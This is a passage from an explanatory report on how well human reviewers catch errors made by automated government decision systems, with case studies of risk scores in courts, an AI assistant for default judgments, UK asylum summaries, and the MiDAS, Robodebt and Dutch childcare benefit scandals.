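In most of the systems described so far, a machine prepares or proposes a decision and a person checks it. A claimant's risk of a wrong decision therefore depends on both the machine's accuracy and the reviewer, who may miss the machine's mistakes or change correct decisions.

### The errors that remain after review

*Residual error* is the share of cases that are still wrong after review. It consists of the machine's mistakes that the reviewer misses, plus the correct outcomes that the reviewer wrongly changes. If the machine is wrong in a share *m* of cases, and the reviewer catches a share *c* of its mistakes but spoils a share *s* of its correct outcomes, the residual error is

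*m*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *m*)*s*.

Suppose a machine decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer who checks every case and corrects half of the mistakes leaves 50. If the same reviewer wrongly overturns 5 percent of the 900 correct decisions, that adds 45, so 95 cases end up wrong, only five fewer than without review. A better reviewer, who corrects 70 percent of the mistakes and wrongly overturns 1 percent of the correct decisions, leaves 30 and adds 9, for an error rate of 3.9 percent.

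The table shows what happens when the same two reviewers check machines of different quality.

| Machine's error rate | After the weaker reviewer | After the better reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 18.5 percent | 9.7 percent |
| 10 percent | 9.5 percent | 3.9 percent |
| 2 percent | 5.9 percent | 1.6 percent |

The weaker reviewer lowers the error rate of a poor machine but nearly triples that of a good one. When a case has only two possible outcomes, review reduces errors only if more than half of the reviewer's changes, or *overrides*, are right. A machine that is wrong 2 percent of the time gets 49 cases right for every one it gets wrong, so the reviewer has far more chances to introduce a mistake than to fix one. If an agency upgrades its software and keeps the same review process, review could therefore start adding more errors than it removes.

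With the machine that is wrong 10 percent of the time, the weaker reviewer overrides 95 outcomes and the better one overrides 79, so frequent overrides don't prove careful checking.

Review does the most good when the agency directs it at outcomes that are often wrong. In the fraud example, where 9,500 of the 14,000 accusations were false, the weaker reviewer would clear 4,750 innocent people and let off 225 fraudsters. That is a large improvement, but more than half of the people still accused would be innocent. Even the better reviewer would leave 2,850 innocent people accused.

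### The argument against oversight policies

Laws that require human review generally assume that reviewers can do it well. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. The policies rarely cite evidence that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, and Green argues that most research suggests they can't.

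Automation bias is the tendency to overlook a problem because the machine raised no alert, or to follow its advice when other evidence contradicts it. Training reduces this tendency but does not remove it, and neither does telling people to verify the output. When London police tested live facial recognition, officers judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they actually were. People may also trust wrong advice more when it comes with an explanation of how the algorithm reached it.

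People also reject good advice. In several experiments that Green cites, participants were typically wrong about when to depart from an algorithm. That means the reviewer's catch rate is too low and the spoil rate is too high. Green attributes this partly to the job itself. Agencies buy these systems because the systems forecast better than staff do, then ask staff to spot the bad forecasts, which is harder than making a forecast from scratch.

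Green also objects that oversight policies protect bad systems from criticism. An agency can answer complaints about an unreliable program by pointing to the person who checks it, and blame that person when something goes wrong. In Detroit, for example, police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The detective took the blame for a system that the chief and its suppliers had chosen to use.

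Courts can fall into the same reasoning. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court was reassured that the trial judge would have imposed the same sentence without the risk score. Green points out that a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and it must then be good enough to justify those changes.

Green proposes *institutional oversight* in place of individual reviewers. Before using an algorithm for serious decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing and show by experiment that people can oversee it. Developers would test it first on members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then on the officials who would use it. The agency would have to publish the results and get approval from the public or an elected body before going ahead. Cambridge, Massachusetts, similarly requires city departments to get the council's consent before using surveillance technology.

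Under the proposal, if a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the machine should do most of the work, and too much human involvement could lower the quality of decisions. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide alone. For cases in between, people should decide by default, and the agency should add an algorithm only if research shows that it helps them.

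Some of the evidence is more favorable to human review. In one experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, participants who saw an algorithm's advice predicted reoffending better than participants who did not, though still worse than the algorithm alone. Whether that result supports human review depends on whether the agency would otherwise rely on people alone or on the algorithm alone. Green also acknowledges a study of child welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors, and leaves open how much oversight could improve with better design. Even so, an agency that relies on reviewers to make a system safe should know roughly how many mistakes they catch.

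### Judges who see risk scores

Criminal courts have used risk scores long enough for researchers to observe how human reviewers behave in practice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, that judges often override them, and that there is little sign that judges rely on them too much.

The cleanest evidence comes from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges at first hearings chose between cash bail and release on a signed promise to return. In randomly selected hearings, the judge also saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 hearings. Random selection made the two groups of defendants comparable, so the researchers could estimate the recommendation's effect on judges' error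 rates without knowing how defendants given cash bail would have behaved if released on a signed promise instead.

Judges who did not see the tool's recommendation still made the decision it recommended in 70 percent of hearings. Judges who saw it did so 5.6 percentage points more often, so most of their agreement with the tool would have happened anyway. Seeing the recommendation did not change their error rate. The tool on its own would have made more mistakes than the judges.

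Judges may override a tool even when it predicts well, as happened in Virginia. In the early 2000s the state began giving judges risk scores for people convicted of nonviolent felonies, hoping to divert low-risk offenders from prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants whose scores fell just on either side of the cutoff for a diversion recommendation. Those who narrowly qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. The scores did influence judges, but fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion received it. Overall imprisonment for these offenders did not change, the study found no robust fall in reoffending, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

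Age explains part of this. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them high scores, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. If judges had fully followed the tool, young defendants' chance of imprisonment would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older ones, but it actually rose by 4. The judges may have predicted the risk correctly and decided that a 19-year-old deserved another chance. The published version of the study, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), estimates that strict adherence would have reduced imprisonment overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

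Some of the discretion was less defensible. Judges were more likely to be lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. Racial disparities grew in the courts where the tool had the most influence.

Bail decisions are a stricter test of overrides because the law in some places requires judges to consider only whether a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied one such city in the mid-Atlantic region. Judges there rejected 12 percent of the algorithm's recommendations to release defendants and 54 percent of its recommendations to detain them, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

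A judge who releases more people than the algorithm advises will see more misconduct, but this may reflect a preference for leniency rather than poor forecasting. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct would have occurred if the algorithm had chosen which 80 percent to release. On average, the judges' choices raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent, compared with the algorithm's. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 percent made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10 percent did better, but they were only about six of the 62 judges in the sample.

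The successful judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for similar-looking defendants, but differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the successful judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and ability to pay, while the less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges were also more likely to have worked in law enforcement. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became more likely to detain unrelated low-risk defendants.

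These results seem to conflict with the Wisconsin trial, where judges made fewer mistakes than the tool. But the Wisconsin trial used a different tool and scored mistakes differently. Its tool recommended cash bail in more than a third of hearings, while judges working without it imposed cash bail in a quarter. Because the researchers counted each unnecessary bail order as an error, judges could score better simply by being more lenient. The comparison at equal release rates removes that advantage and tests only whether judges pick the right people to release. Judges may well be better than a harsh tool at deciding how many people to detain, but worse than a good tool at deciding which people to detain.

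How a court presents a forecast also affects what judges decide. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that judges in Kentucky changed their bail decisions when the state added recommendations to its risk predictions, even though the predictions stayed the same. Public pressure can also make judges follow an algorithm more. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct by defendants barely changed, so following the algorithm more did not make the judges' decisions noticeably more accurate.

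Judges have far more status and independence than junior caseworkers, so their willingness to override is weak evidence about benefit offices.

### Default judgments in Los Angeles

A risk score is hard to check because nobody yet knows what the defendant will do. Many errors in legal paperwork are easier to check because the answer is in the file. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could help people find such errors in debt cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County.

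A *default judgment* is a ruling for the party that sued, made because the other side did not respond. Only 6 percent of people sued over debts in this court respond, so usually nobody points out that a claim was filed too late or names the wrong amount. Court staff have to find such problems themselves. They receive up to 30,000 requests for these judgments a year and spend about four minutes on each, on average. The files in the study averaged 55 pages.

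The researchers first audited 188 cases, all brought by companies that buy unpaid debts and all granted by the court. Three law students trained by a practising lawyer checked each file, and the majority decided. They spent about 14 minutes on a file. In 4 percent of the cases, they found major defects that should have prevented any judgment, such as a missed legal deadline or missing evidence of who owned the debt. In 10 percent, inconsistencies should have reduced the amount awarded, and 32 percent contained errors that the company should have corrected before the court ruled.

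At 30,000 requests a year, a 4 percent rate would mean about 1,200 judgments that the court should have refused. In the audit, researchers sampled 92 cases from all requests, and six had defects serious enough to bar judgment. The court had rejected none of the 92, so its human reviewers, who were checking a company's paperwork with no machine to defer to, missed all six. Six cases give only a rough estimate of the court's catch rate.

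The researchers then built a "Default Assistant" using GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. For each legal requirement, the assistant searches the file, copies out the relevant quotations and tables, and checks that they appear there before recommending whether to mark the requirement as satisfied. The reviewer sees the recommendation with its quotations and can open the original page with the passage highlighted. The researchers chose this design because research on automation bias suggests that people rely less on wrong advice when they can check it against evidence than when they read only an account of the machine's reasoning.

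In the trial, 66 law students trained for 80 minutes and then reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. One group worked with the assistant and the other without it, in separate rooms, and both used the same on-screen checklist. The table compares both groups' accuracy with the assistant's own, in percent.

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
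|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date proved and claim within time limit | 78 | 87 | 88 |
| Balance proved | 86 | 94 | 95 |
| Debtor's address proved | 85 | 89 | 92 |
| Ownership of the debt proved | 88 | 92 | 93 |
| Debtor's agreement to the debt shown | 95 | 96 | 98 |
| Sworn declaration included | 97 | 98 | 99 |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90 | 93 | 91 |

On average, the assistant raised students' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut their time per requirement by 26 percent. The assisted students took about four and a quarter minutes for the seven requirements, close to the time the court takes now.

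In the same table, student review of the assistant's advice cut the error rate for the debtor's address from 11 percent to 8 percent, made almost no difference for the payment date, and raised the error rate for the last requirement from 7 percent to 9 percent. The students did better than the assistant on six of the seven requirements, but usually by only one or two percentage points, and the study did not show that this advantage was more than chance. Most of the gain over unaided review came from the assistant.

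Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. But on several requirements they accepted some wrong recommendations in cases that unaided students had judged correctly. Citations reduced the opportunity for automation bias but did not eliminate it. Following the assistant's advice helped the students more than it hurt them.

The study provides less evidence about the defects that matter most, because only 11 of the reviews in each group involved a defect that should have barred judgment. Assisted students caught nine of these and unaided students caught eight. The result was clearer for judgments that should have been smaller, where assisted students caught 17 of 18 problems and unaided students caught 11. Among filings with no correctable error, the assistant lowered the share in which students wrongly found one from 31 percent to 18 percent.

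Students in the trial had up to ten minutes for a case, compared with about four in the court, and a checklist that the court's standard procedure does not provide. Even the students without AI help rejected far more defective cases than the court had. A checklist and a few more minutes might therefore bring much of the improvement without any AI, but the trial cannot show how much because both groups had them. However, the students were new to the work, while court staff have often handled hundreds of cases.

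The researchers also replaced defendants' names with names that people associate with different races and genders, and found that the assistant's accuracy hardly changed. A newer model than GPT-4.1 would probably make fewer mistakes. But by the arithmetic above, a better assistant also gives reviewers fewer wrong answers to fix and more right answers to change by mistake, and people who rarely find a mistake may stop looking for one. A four-hour session is too short to reveal such habits, but Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study in the court that could.

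### Asylum summaries in Britain

The British government has adopted a similar tool with much less evidence about how people check it. Its Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a language model to condense applicants' interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages. A caseworker then decides the claim. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot that ran in two phases between May and October 2024.

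Caseworkers with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster than colleagues without it, a 32 percent reduction in time. Sampled decisions from both groups met the department's quality standards at similar rates. But technical specialists had read every summary before caseworkers saw it and removed the 9 percent that were inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore did not measure how many faulty summaries caseworkers would have caught.

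In the survey, 23 percent of users also said they were not fully confident in the summaries that remained, although only 26 people responded, so this is about six caseworkers. Only 42 percent thought the summaries contained the right amount of information. None of the caseworkers interviewed felt that a summary had influenced their decisions, but this is limited reassurance because people often fail to notice when a machine has influenced them.

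Unlike the Los Angeles assistant, the pilot version did not show where in the transcript its information came from. The designers left out references to keep the tool simple, so a caseworker who doubted a sentence had to search the transcript to check it. Some caseworkers said the lack of references limited the time they saved.

The tool went into operational use on 27 April 2026. A week earlier, when asked in Parliament about error rates, the minister, Norris, could give only the pilot's figures (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*). A member of Parliament then asked how the department would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries away from caseworkers. Norris answered that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding, that the department regularly checks the quality of interviews and decisions, and that it was still setting out arrangements for evaluation and feedback. He mentioned no specialist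 who would read the summaries first, so on this account caseworkers now have to catch the errors that such a specialist would have filtered out.

If the tool makes mistakes as often as it did in the pilot, about 90 in every 1,000 summaries will reach caseworkers with something wrong or missing. Nobody has published the proportion of these that caseworkers notice, but if it were 70 percent, they would overlook 27. An overlooked flaw may not change the decision, because the caseworker may remember the interview or find the missing fact in another document. But a summary that omits an episode of torture could lead a caseworker to think the applicant invented it later.

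The duty to read everything would be a good safeguard if caseworkers had time for it. It also raises a doubt about the time the tool saves. Based on the pilot's figures, reviewing a transcript took about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it. Caseworkers may read the same pages faster because the summary shows them what to look for, or they may skim. The evaluation did not measure which happened. Later quality checks can find some bad decisions, but they examine only a sample.

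Critics have concentrated on what applicants can do about mistakes. *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a report by the digital rights campaign Open Rights Group, says that the department does not tell applicants about the tool and that nobody outside the department knows whether the 9 percent of summaries that were bad mainly affected applicants of particular nationalities or languages. The group also commissioned a legal opinion, which EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims* summarises. The barristers found no safeguard that requires caseworkers to compare a summary with its source, and argued that applicants have a right to see the summaries. Applicants could then check the summaries themselves. They know what they said in the interview and have strong reason to read carefully, though many would need a translation.

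### When review works

The Los Angeles students improved when they worked with a machine, but the Wisconsin judges did not. The difference probably has much to do with how easily each group could check the machine's answers. A student who reads that the last payment was on 4 December 2022 can open the cited page and check the date in seconds. A judge who reads that a defendant is high-risk has to make a separate forecast to assess whether the machine's is plausible. Review is most likely to catch mistakes when checking an answer takes much less work than producing it.

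Omissions in a summary are hard to catch. A caseworker can use references to verify what the summary contains, but has to read the whole transcript to find what it leaves out. An agency can reduce this problem by having the tool answer fixed questions, as the Los Angeles assistant does. For example, if the tool has to report whether the applicant described being detained, and on which page, missing the detention produces a wrong answer that someone can check.

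*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates two ways for American food stamp offices to review high-risk files. Reviewers either search whole sections or first check specific discrepancies that an AI has flagged, such as a wage that doesn't match a payslip. In the simulation, searching by risk score alone cost about seven times as much as combining the scores with flags. The result depends on the assumptions that reviewers take five minutes per flag and correct 80 percent of the real errors, but take ten minutes to search one section and have only a 50 percent chance of correcting its errors. Nobody has measured those rates for such a system. The AI also cannot flag income that an applicant never mentioned.

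Citations and reliable statements of confidence can also reduce how much people have to review. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested four language models on six document tasks from financial firms. Without a stated confidence level, reviewers had no basis for skipping any of the output. When the output included citations and a confidence level, reviewers could check 49 percent of it and still keep the remaining errors below 1 percent in 17 of 20 set-ups. Having the model check its own work took more than twice as long as the plain version and brought no detectable gain in accuracy.

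This saving would probably not carry over to asylum interviews. When the models summarised long financial filings, their stated confidence barely distinguished correct statements from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.52, where 0.5 is guessing. An agency that sent a specialist only the summaries the model marked as uncertain would miss about as many mistakes as if it had chosen at random.

Reviewers need time to check the citations, even when a recommendation is well cited. A manager who sees that a tool saves 23 minutes per case will be tempted to raise the daily target to use up that time, and checking will be the first thing cut. Britain's borders inspector already thought that pressure for productivity had contributed to worse asylum decisions in late 2025. An agency could instead set a minimum review time for serious cases and let reviewers keep part of the time saved.

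Some experiments suggest that people use algorithms better if they form a preliminary view before seeing the output. Judge Rodriguez in Texas does something similar by deciding a case before letting AI draft the ruling. But a reviewer who decides first has done the whole job, so the agency loses most of the time it hoped to save. That may be justified in asylum or bail cases, or in a sample of other cases, but it is hard to justify for every missing payslip.

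An agency also has to find out whether its reviewers catch mistakes, and it can't do this by combining results from different places. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) explains why two sound studies may not support a conclusion drawn from both. A supplier may show that its model is 90 percent accurate on test questions, and a university may show that lawyers catch 70 percent of another system's errors. Those results don't establish that uncaught errors will affect 3 percent of a benefit office's decisions. The office's cases may be harder, its staff busier and the model's mistakes less obvious. The agency has to measure the catch and spoil rates in the formula using its own reviewers and system.

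The agency could measure how many machine mistakes reviewers catch, and how many correct results they wrongly change, by planting test cases in their ordinary work. Some test cases would contain a known mistake and others a correct result, and reviewers would not know which cases were tests. Green wants experiments before a system starts and monitoring afterwards, and planted cases would work for both.

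Such a test needs more cases than an agency might expect. If a reviewer catches seven of ten planted mistakes, the true catch rate could be from about 35 to 93 percent. With 70 out of 100, the range narrows to about 60 to 79 percent. To get enough cases, most agencies would have to pool results from several reviewers. They would also need to check the answer key carefully. In Ahuja's study, one answer key was wrong, so two models lost marks for correct answers, while a third looked perfect because it had made the same mistake as the key.

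The Home Office could test whether caseworkers catch the machine's mistakes by using the 9 percent of pilot summaries that its specialists removed as flawed. It could mix these with sound summaries in a training exercise, keep the usual time limits, and count how many flaws the caseworkers notice. If they missed most of them, the department would have good reason to bring the specialists back.

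## What happens to the people who are wrongly decided against

When a reviewer misses a machine's mistake, the person it affects has to get the decision changed. How often people succeed matters as much as how often the machine is wrong. An agency that wrongly refuses 10 percent of its claimants but corrects four-fifths of those refusals leaves 2 percent of claimants with a wrong result. An agency that wrongly refuses 5 percent but corrects one in twelve of those refusals leaves 4.6 percent with a wrong result.

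### How many mistakes appeals correct

Suppose an agency wrongly refuses payments to 10,000 people. If 10 percent of them appeal and 80 percent of those appeals succeed, the appeals correct 800 refusals. The other 9,200, or 92 percent, stand. Even if better hearings made every appeal succeed, only 200 more people would get their money, whereas doubling the number of appeals would help 800 more at the same success rate.

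Real appeal statistics rarely show how many wrong decisions stand, because hardly anyone re-examines cases that people did not appeal. Michigan is an exception. Its Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS to find fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. According to the agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), appeals had resolved 4,955 fraud cases from that period. Staff then re-examined 62,784 cases that nobody had appealed and reversed the fraud finding in about 44,000.

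On those figures, people appealed about 7 percent of the fraud findings. The agency did not say how many of these appeals succeeded, but in the year to September 2016, judges reversed or modified 41 percent of all the agency decisions they heard. At that rate, appeals would have corrected about 2,000 of the roughly 46,000 wrong findings, or 4 percent.

The count of appeals may be too low, however. In August 2015 the agency took 8,500 cases back from a backlog of hearings so its own staff could review them. FOX 17 (2015) reported that staff had reviewed 7,328 and confirmed fraud in only 582. If the 8,500 cases were fraud appeals that the later count left out, the share of wrong findings that appeals would have corrected rises to about 17 percent, which still leaves more than four in five uncorrected.

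### The insurer's "90 percent error rate"

Appeals are also a poor guide to how often a system is wrong. A federal lawsuit in Minnesota alleges that a private insurer used an AI model known to have a 90 percent error rate to override doctors and deny care to elderly patients in Medicare Advantage, the privately run part of America's public health insurance for older people. The Volokh Conspiracy's *System Errors and Due Process*, a legal blog post, says that the tool is proprietary and that the company refused requests for more information about it. The post's author knew of no independent research on its performance.

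The plaintiffs' figure is based on denials that patients appealed. Suppose the tool produces 100,000 denials, patients appeal 200 of them, and 180 appeals succeed. The reversal rate is 90 percent, but nobody has examined the other 99,800 denials, so the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.18 percent to 99.98 percent.

As with the veterans' claims, the contested cases probably contain more mistakes than the rest. A tool that was wrong in 10 percent of its denials could produce the same 200 appeals if 180 of the 10,000 wrongly denied patients appealed and only 20 of the 90,000 correctly denied patients did. The figure also leaves out the tool's approvals, so it doesn't measure accuracy.

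Appeals can make a system look better than it is, because people who never learn of an accusation can't appeal it, however strong their case. Michigan's judges changed 41 percent of the decisions they heard, while the agency reversed 70 percent of the fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The comparison is rough because the judges' figure covers every kind of decision, not just fraud findings.

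The allegation against the insurer may be right, but only an independent check of a random sample of all the denials could confirm it. Federal regulations that took effect in 2024 forbid these insurers from relying on AI alone for such decisions.

### Michigan's fraud findings

In *Code and Consequences*, a study of automated fraud detection in public benefits, Gilman (2026) explains why so few people in Michigan appealed. When the agency adopted the MiDAS fraud detection system, it laid off a third of its staff, including nearly all of its fraud investigators. MiDAS compared what claimants had reported with other records going back six years. When it found a discrepancy, it posted a questionnaire to the person's online account and gave them ten days to answer. Many had stopped claiming long before and had no reason to log in, and the agency did not email, write or phone to tell them to.

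If claimants did not answer, the system recorded a finding of fraud. The agency then sent a demand for money, often to an old address, without explaining what they had done wrong. They had 30 days to appeal, and more than 90 percent of calls to the helpline went unanswered. Much of this account comes from claimants' lawsuits, but the state's own review confirms how unreliable the findings were.

In practice, the claimant had to disprove fraud, and the agency treated silence as proof of it. A claimant who was overpaid $1,000 because of an honest mistake owed $1,000, but a finding of fraud could add a $4,000 penalty. The agency took the money from wages and tax refunds. The penalties it collected rose from $3 million a year to $69 million. Gilman writes in one place that more than 1,000 people went bankrupt and in another that more than 11,000 did.

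One of the main faults was that MiDAS spread each quarter's wages evenly over 13 weeks. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but eligibility for benefits depended on earnings in each week. A worker who earned $6,500 in the first six weeks and then lost the job would appear to have earned $500 in every week, including the weeks in which they truthfully reported earning nothing.

The state's review separated the cases that the computer had decided alone from those it had passed to an investigator.

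| | Cases nobody had appealed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85 percent |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44 percent |
| All | 62,784 | 70 percent |

The better-known figure of 93 percent, which Gilman and Ho et al. both quote, comes from an earlier, incomplete review of computer-only cases. At that point the state had checked 22,427 of about 53,600 cases (Associated Press, 2017). Most of the people whose fraud findings the state reversed had received money they weren't entitled to, but had not meant to deceive anyone.

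Investigators worked on more than a third of these cases, and 44 percent of the findings they handled were still wrong. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's May 2017 report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, shows why. Of the 6,872 staff-assisted findings reversed by then, 72 percent depended on averaged wages. Averaging was the agency's normal practice until the US Department of Labor disallowed it, so an investigator could follow every instruction and still accuse an innocent person. Another 15 percent of the reversals happened because someone contacted the claimant and learned something new.

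The gap between 85 and 44 percent does not measure how much the investigators helped, since the cases that reached them may have been different to begin with. A reversal also does not prove that the claimant was out of work, because the agency dropped cases based on averaging unless the employer supplied a week-by-week record, and employers often didn't.

MiDAS applied rules and looked for discrepancies rather than making predictions. Gilman describes it as rudimentary, and its worst faults came from the agency's own policies on averaging and on unanswered questionnaires. The agency stopped making automatic findings in August 2015 and finished its review two years later, so someone accused at the start waited nearly four years. It refunded $20.8 million. A class action over due process, which reached the Michigan Supreme Court in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), settled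 in 2024 for another $20 million. The Michigan Court of Appeals (2023) was still considering the case of a claimant named Scott, who argued that the agency's notices had told her too little and that her time to appeal should not have started until she knew about the accusation.

### Robodebt in Australia

Australia made the same averaging mistake on a much larger scale. Between July 2015 and November 2019, its government used an automated system, later known as Robodebt, to find people who had under-reported their wages while on benefits. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation into six people involved in the scheme, describes how it worked:

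1. The system took a person's wages for the whole year from tax records.
2. It divided them by 26, as if the person had earned the same amount every fortnight.
3. It compared this average with the wages the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to show that they had not under-reported.
5. If they failed to show this, the department demanded money back.

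Suppose a benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of wages above $100 a fortnight. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no wages. Her annual pay of $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight. The system treats this as income she hid in each fortnight she claimed, and calculates that she was overpaid by $450 each time. Over 13 fortnights that comes to a debt of $5,850, when she owes nothing.

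A man who earned $1,000 every fortnight and reported none of it would get the same bill, and his would be correct. Both have the same annual wage, so their tax records look the same. The method works for people with steady pay but not for those with casual or seasonal work, who are also the most likely to move on and off benefits. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* says that Professor Whiteford, who later gave evidence to a public inquiry, had warned about the error in 2017 and remembers thinking that "they can't possibly have done that".

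Officials had compared benefit records with tax records for years before Robodebt, but they treated a mismatch only as a reason to look further. Compliance officers checked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year by hand. Robodebt left most of this work to the recipients, who might need payslips from as far back as 2010. Gilman reports that recipients found it almost impossible to reach a human decision-maker, and that some clicked a "next" button on the website without realising they were admitting the debt.

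The Australian government eventually conceded that it had no legal basis for debts that relied on averaging. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Murphy of the Federal Court of Australia called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration". He found that the government had demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some of these people may have been overpaid, since a debt can be unlawful simply because nobody has proved it.

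The robodebt software worked as officials had designed it, but the policy it applied conflicted with the Social Security Act. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that it might. The government announced refunds in 2020, about five years after the first debts, and paid a further A$112 million under the settlement that Justice Murphy approved. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that the court approved another A$475 million in June 2026. People who choose a fixed payment should receive it by March 2027, but those who want individual assessments will wait until at least mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

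### The Dutch childcare benefit scandal

In the Netherlands, prediction was partly at fault. From 2013, the tax authorities scored applications for childcare benefit with a *risk classification model*, a machine learning system that estimated how likely an application was to contain mistakes. Staff then examined the high-scoring applications. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the staff received no information about why the model had given someone a high score.

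A reviewer who knows only that the computer flagged a case as suspicious can't tell whether the flag came from a missing invoice or a foreign passport. The reviewer therefore can't check the reason, and may search the file until they find something wrong.

One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, concluded in 2020 that this was unnecessary and discriminatory. It also found that officials had used nationality when they searched for organised fraud, so the software was not the only reason whole groups were treated as suspect. Gilman cites a finding that people of foreign descent were about three and a half times as likely as others to come under suspicion.

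A model that learns from past checks can make such a pattern worse. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 applications, each with mistakes in 5 percent of them, and officials check 30 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second. They will find about 15 mistakes in the first group and five in the second. If the developers treat every unchecked application as correct, the model will rate the first group as three times as risky and flag more of its applications for checking.

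Authorities accused as many as 30,000 parents of fraud, and many had to repay sums they could not afford. Parents had to prove their innocence, often without being able to find out which evidence was missing. According to research Gilman cites, the government could not show wrongful intent in 94 percent of cases. Authorities took more than 1,600 children of affected families into foster care. A parliamentary inquiry criticised an attitude of mistrust based on the assumption that 80 percent of recipients were fraudsters.

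That assumption and the harsh recovery rules that turned a suspicion into a ruinous debt were both policies. A better model would have selected fewer innocent parents, but those selected would have faced the same treatment. The government resigned in January 2021, about eight years after the model came into use. Gilman reports that compensation has been slow and that victims' debts have kept growing in the meantime.

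### How automation weakens notice and hearings

Citron (2008) argued in *Technological Due Process* that automation undermines the right to notice and a hearing. Automated systems often don't explain their decisions usefully, so people arrive at a hearing without knowing what they have to disprove. Hearing officers also tend to assume that the computer is right.

The cost-benefit test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* makes wrong automated decisions harder to correct. Citron points out that finding a fault in a program has a high fixed cost, while the benefit builds up slowly across many cases. Suppose experts would charge £500,000 to examine a program that has wrongly taken £2,000 from each of 20,000 people. No claimant would pay that to recover £2,000, and a judge who considered only one claim would think the expense disproportionate. But the same examination could recover £40 million for all 20,000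 people.

Programmers can also change the law by accident when they turn it into code. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2020) describes a benefits system in Colorado that contained more than 900 rules the public had never had a chance to comment on. It cut off health coverage for breast cancer patients by applying income and asset limits that no law authorised, and it refused food stamps to people with past drug convictions, although state law did not exclude them. The policy was lawful, but the code did not match it. A claimant who read the statute would have concluded that they were eligible, but without a record of which rule the program had applied, they would have struggled to show what went wrong.

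Arkansas used the home care program that did not account for amputations. State officials admitted in court that they did not know how it worked, and they and their suppliers had missed the errors that the claimants' lawyers found. Nearly half of the state's recipients were worse off under the program.

Citron proposes relying less on contests between claimants and agencies and more on officials who investigate the system itself. An investigator could test the program with sample cases, compare its rules with the statute and order a correction for everyone. The Volokh Conspiracy post takes a similar view and traces it to the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who argued soon after *Goldberg v. Kelly* that fair hearings could not make benefit decisions accurate unless agencies also checked the quality of their own work.

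### Why the same number of errors can do more harm

Suppose 1,000 people have their benefits reviewed every year for ten years with 90 percent accuracy, so that 1,000 of the 10,000 decisions are wrong. If officials make the mistakes at random, each person will get one wrong decision on average, and the chance of getting wrong decisions in two given consecutive years is one in a hundred. If a program makes the mistakes because it cannot handle irregular wages, the same 100 people may lose their benefits every year, while the other 900 never get a wrong decision.

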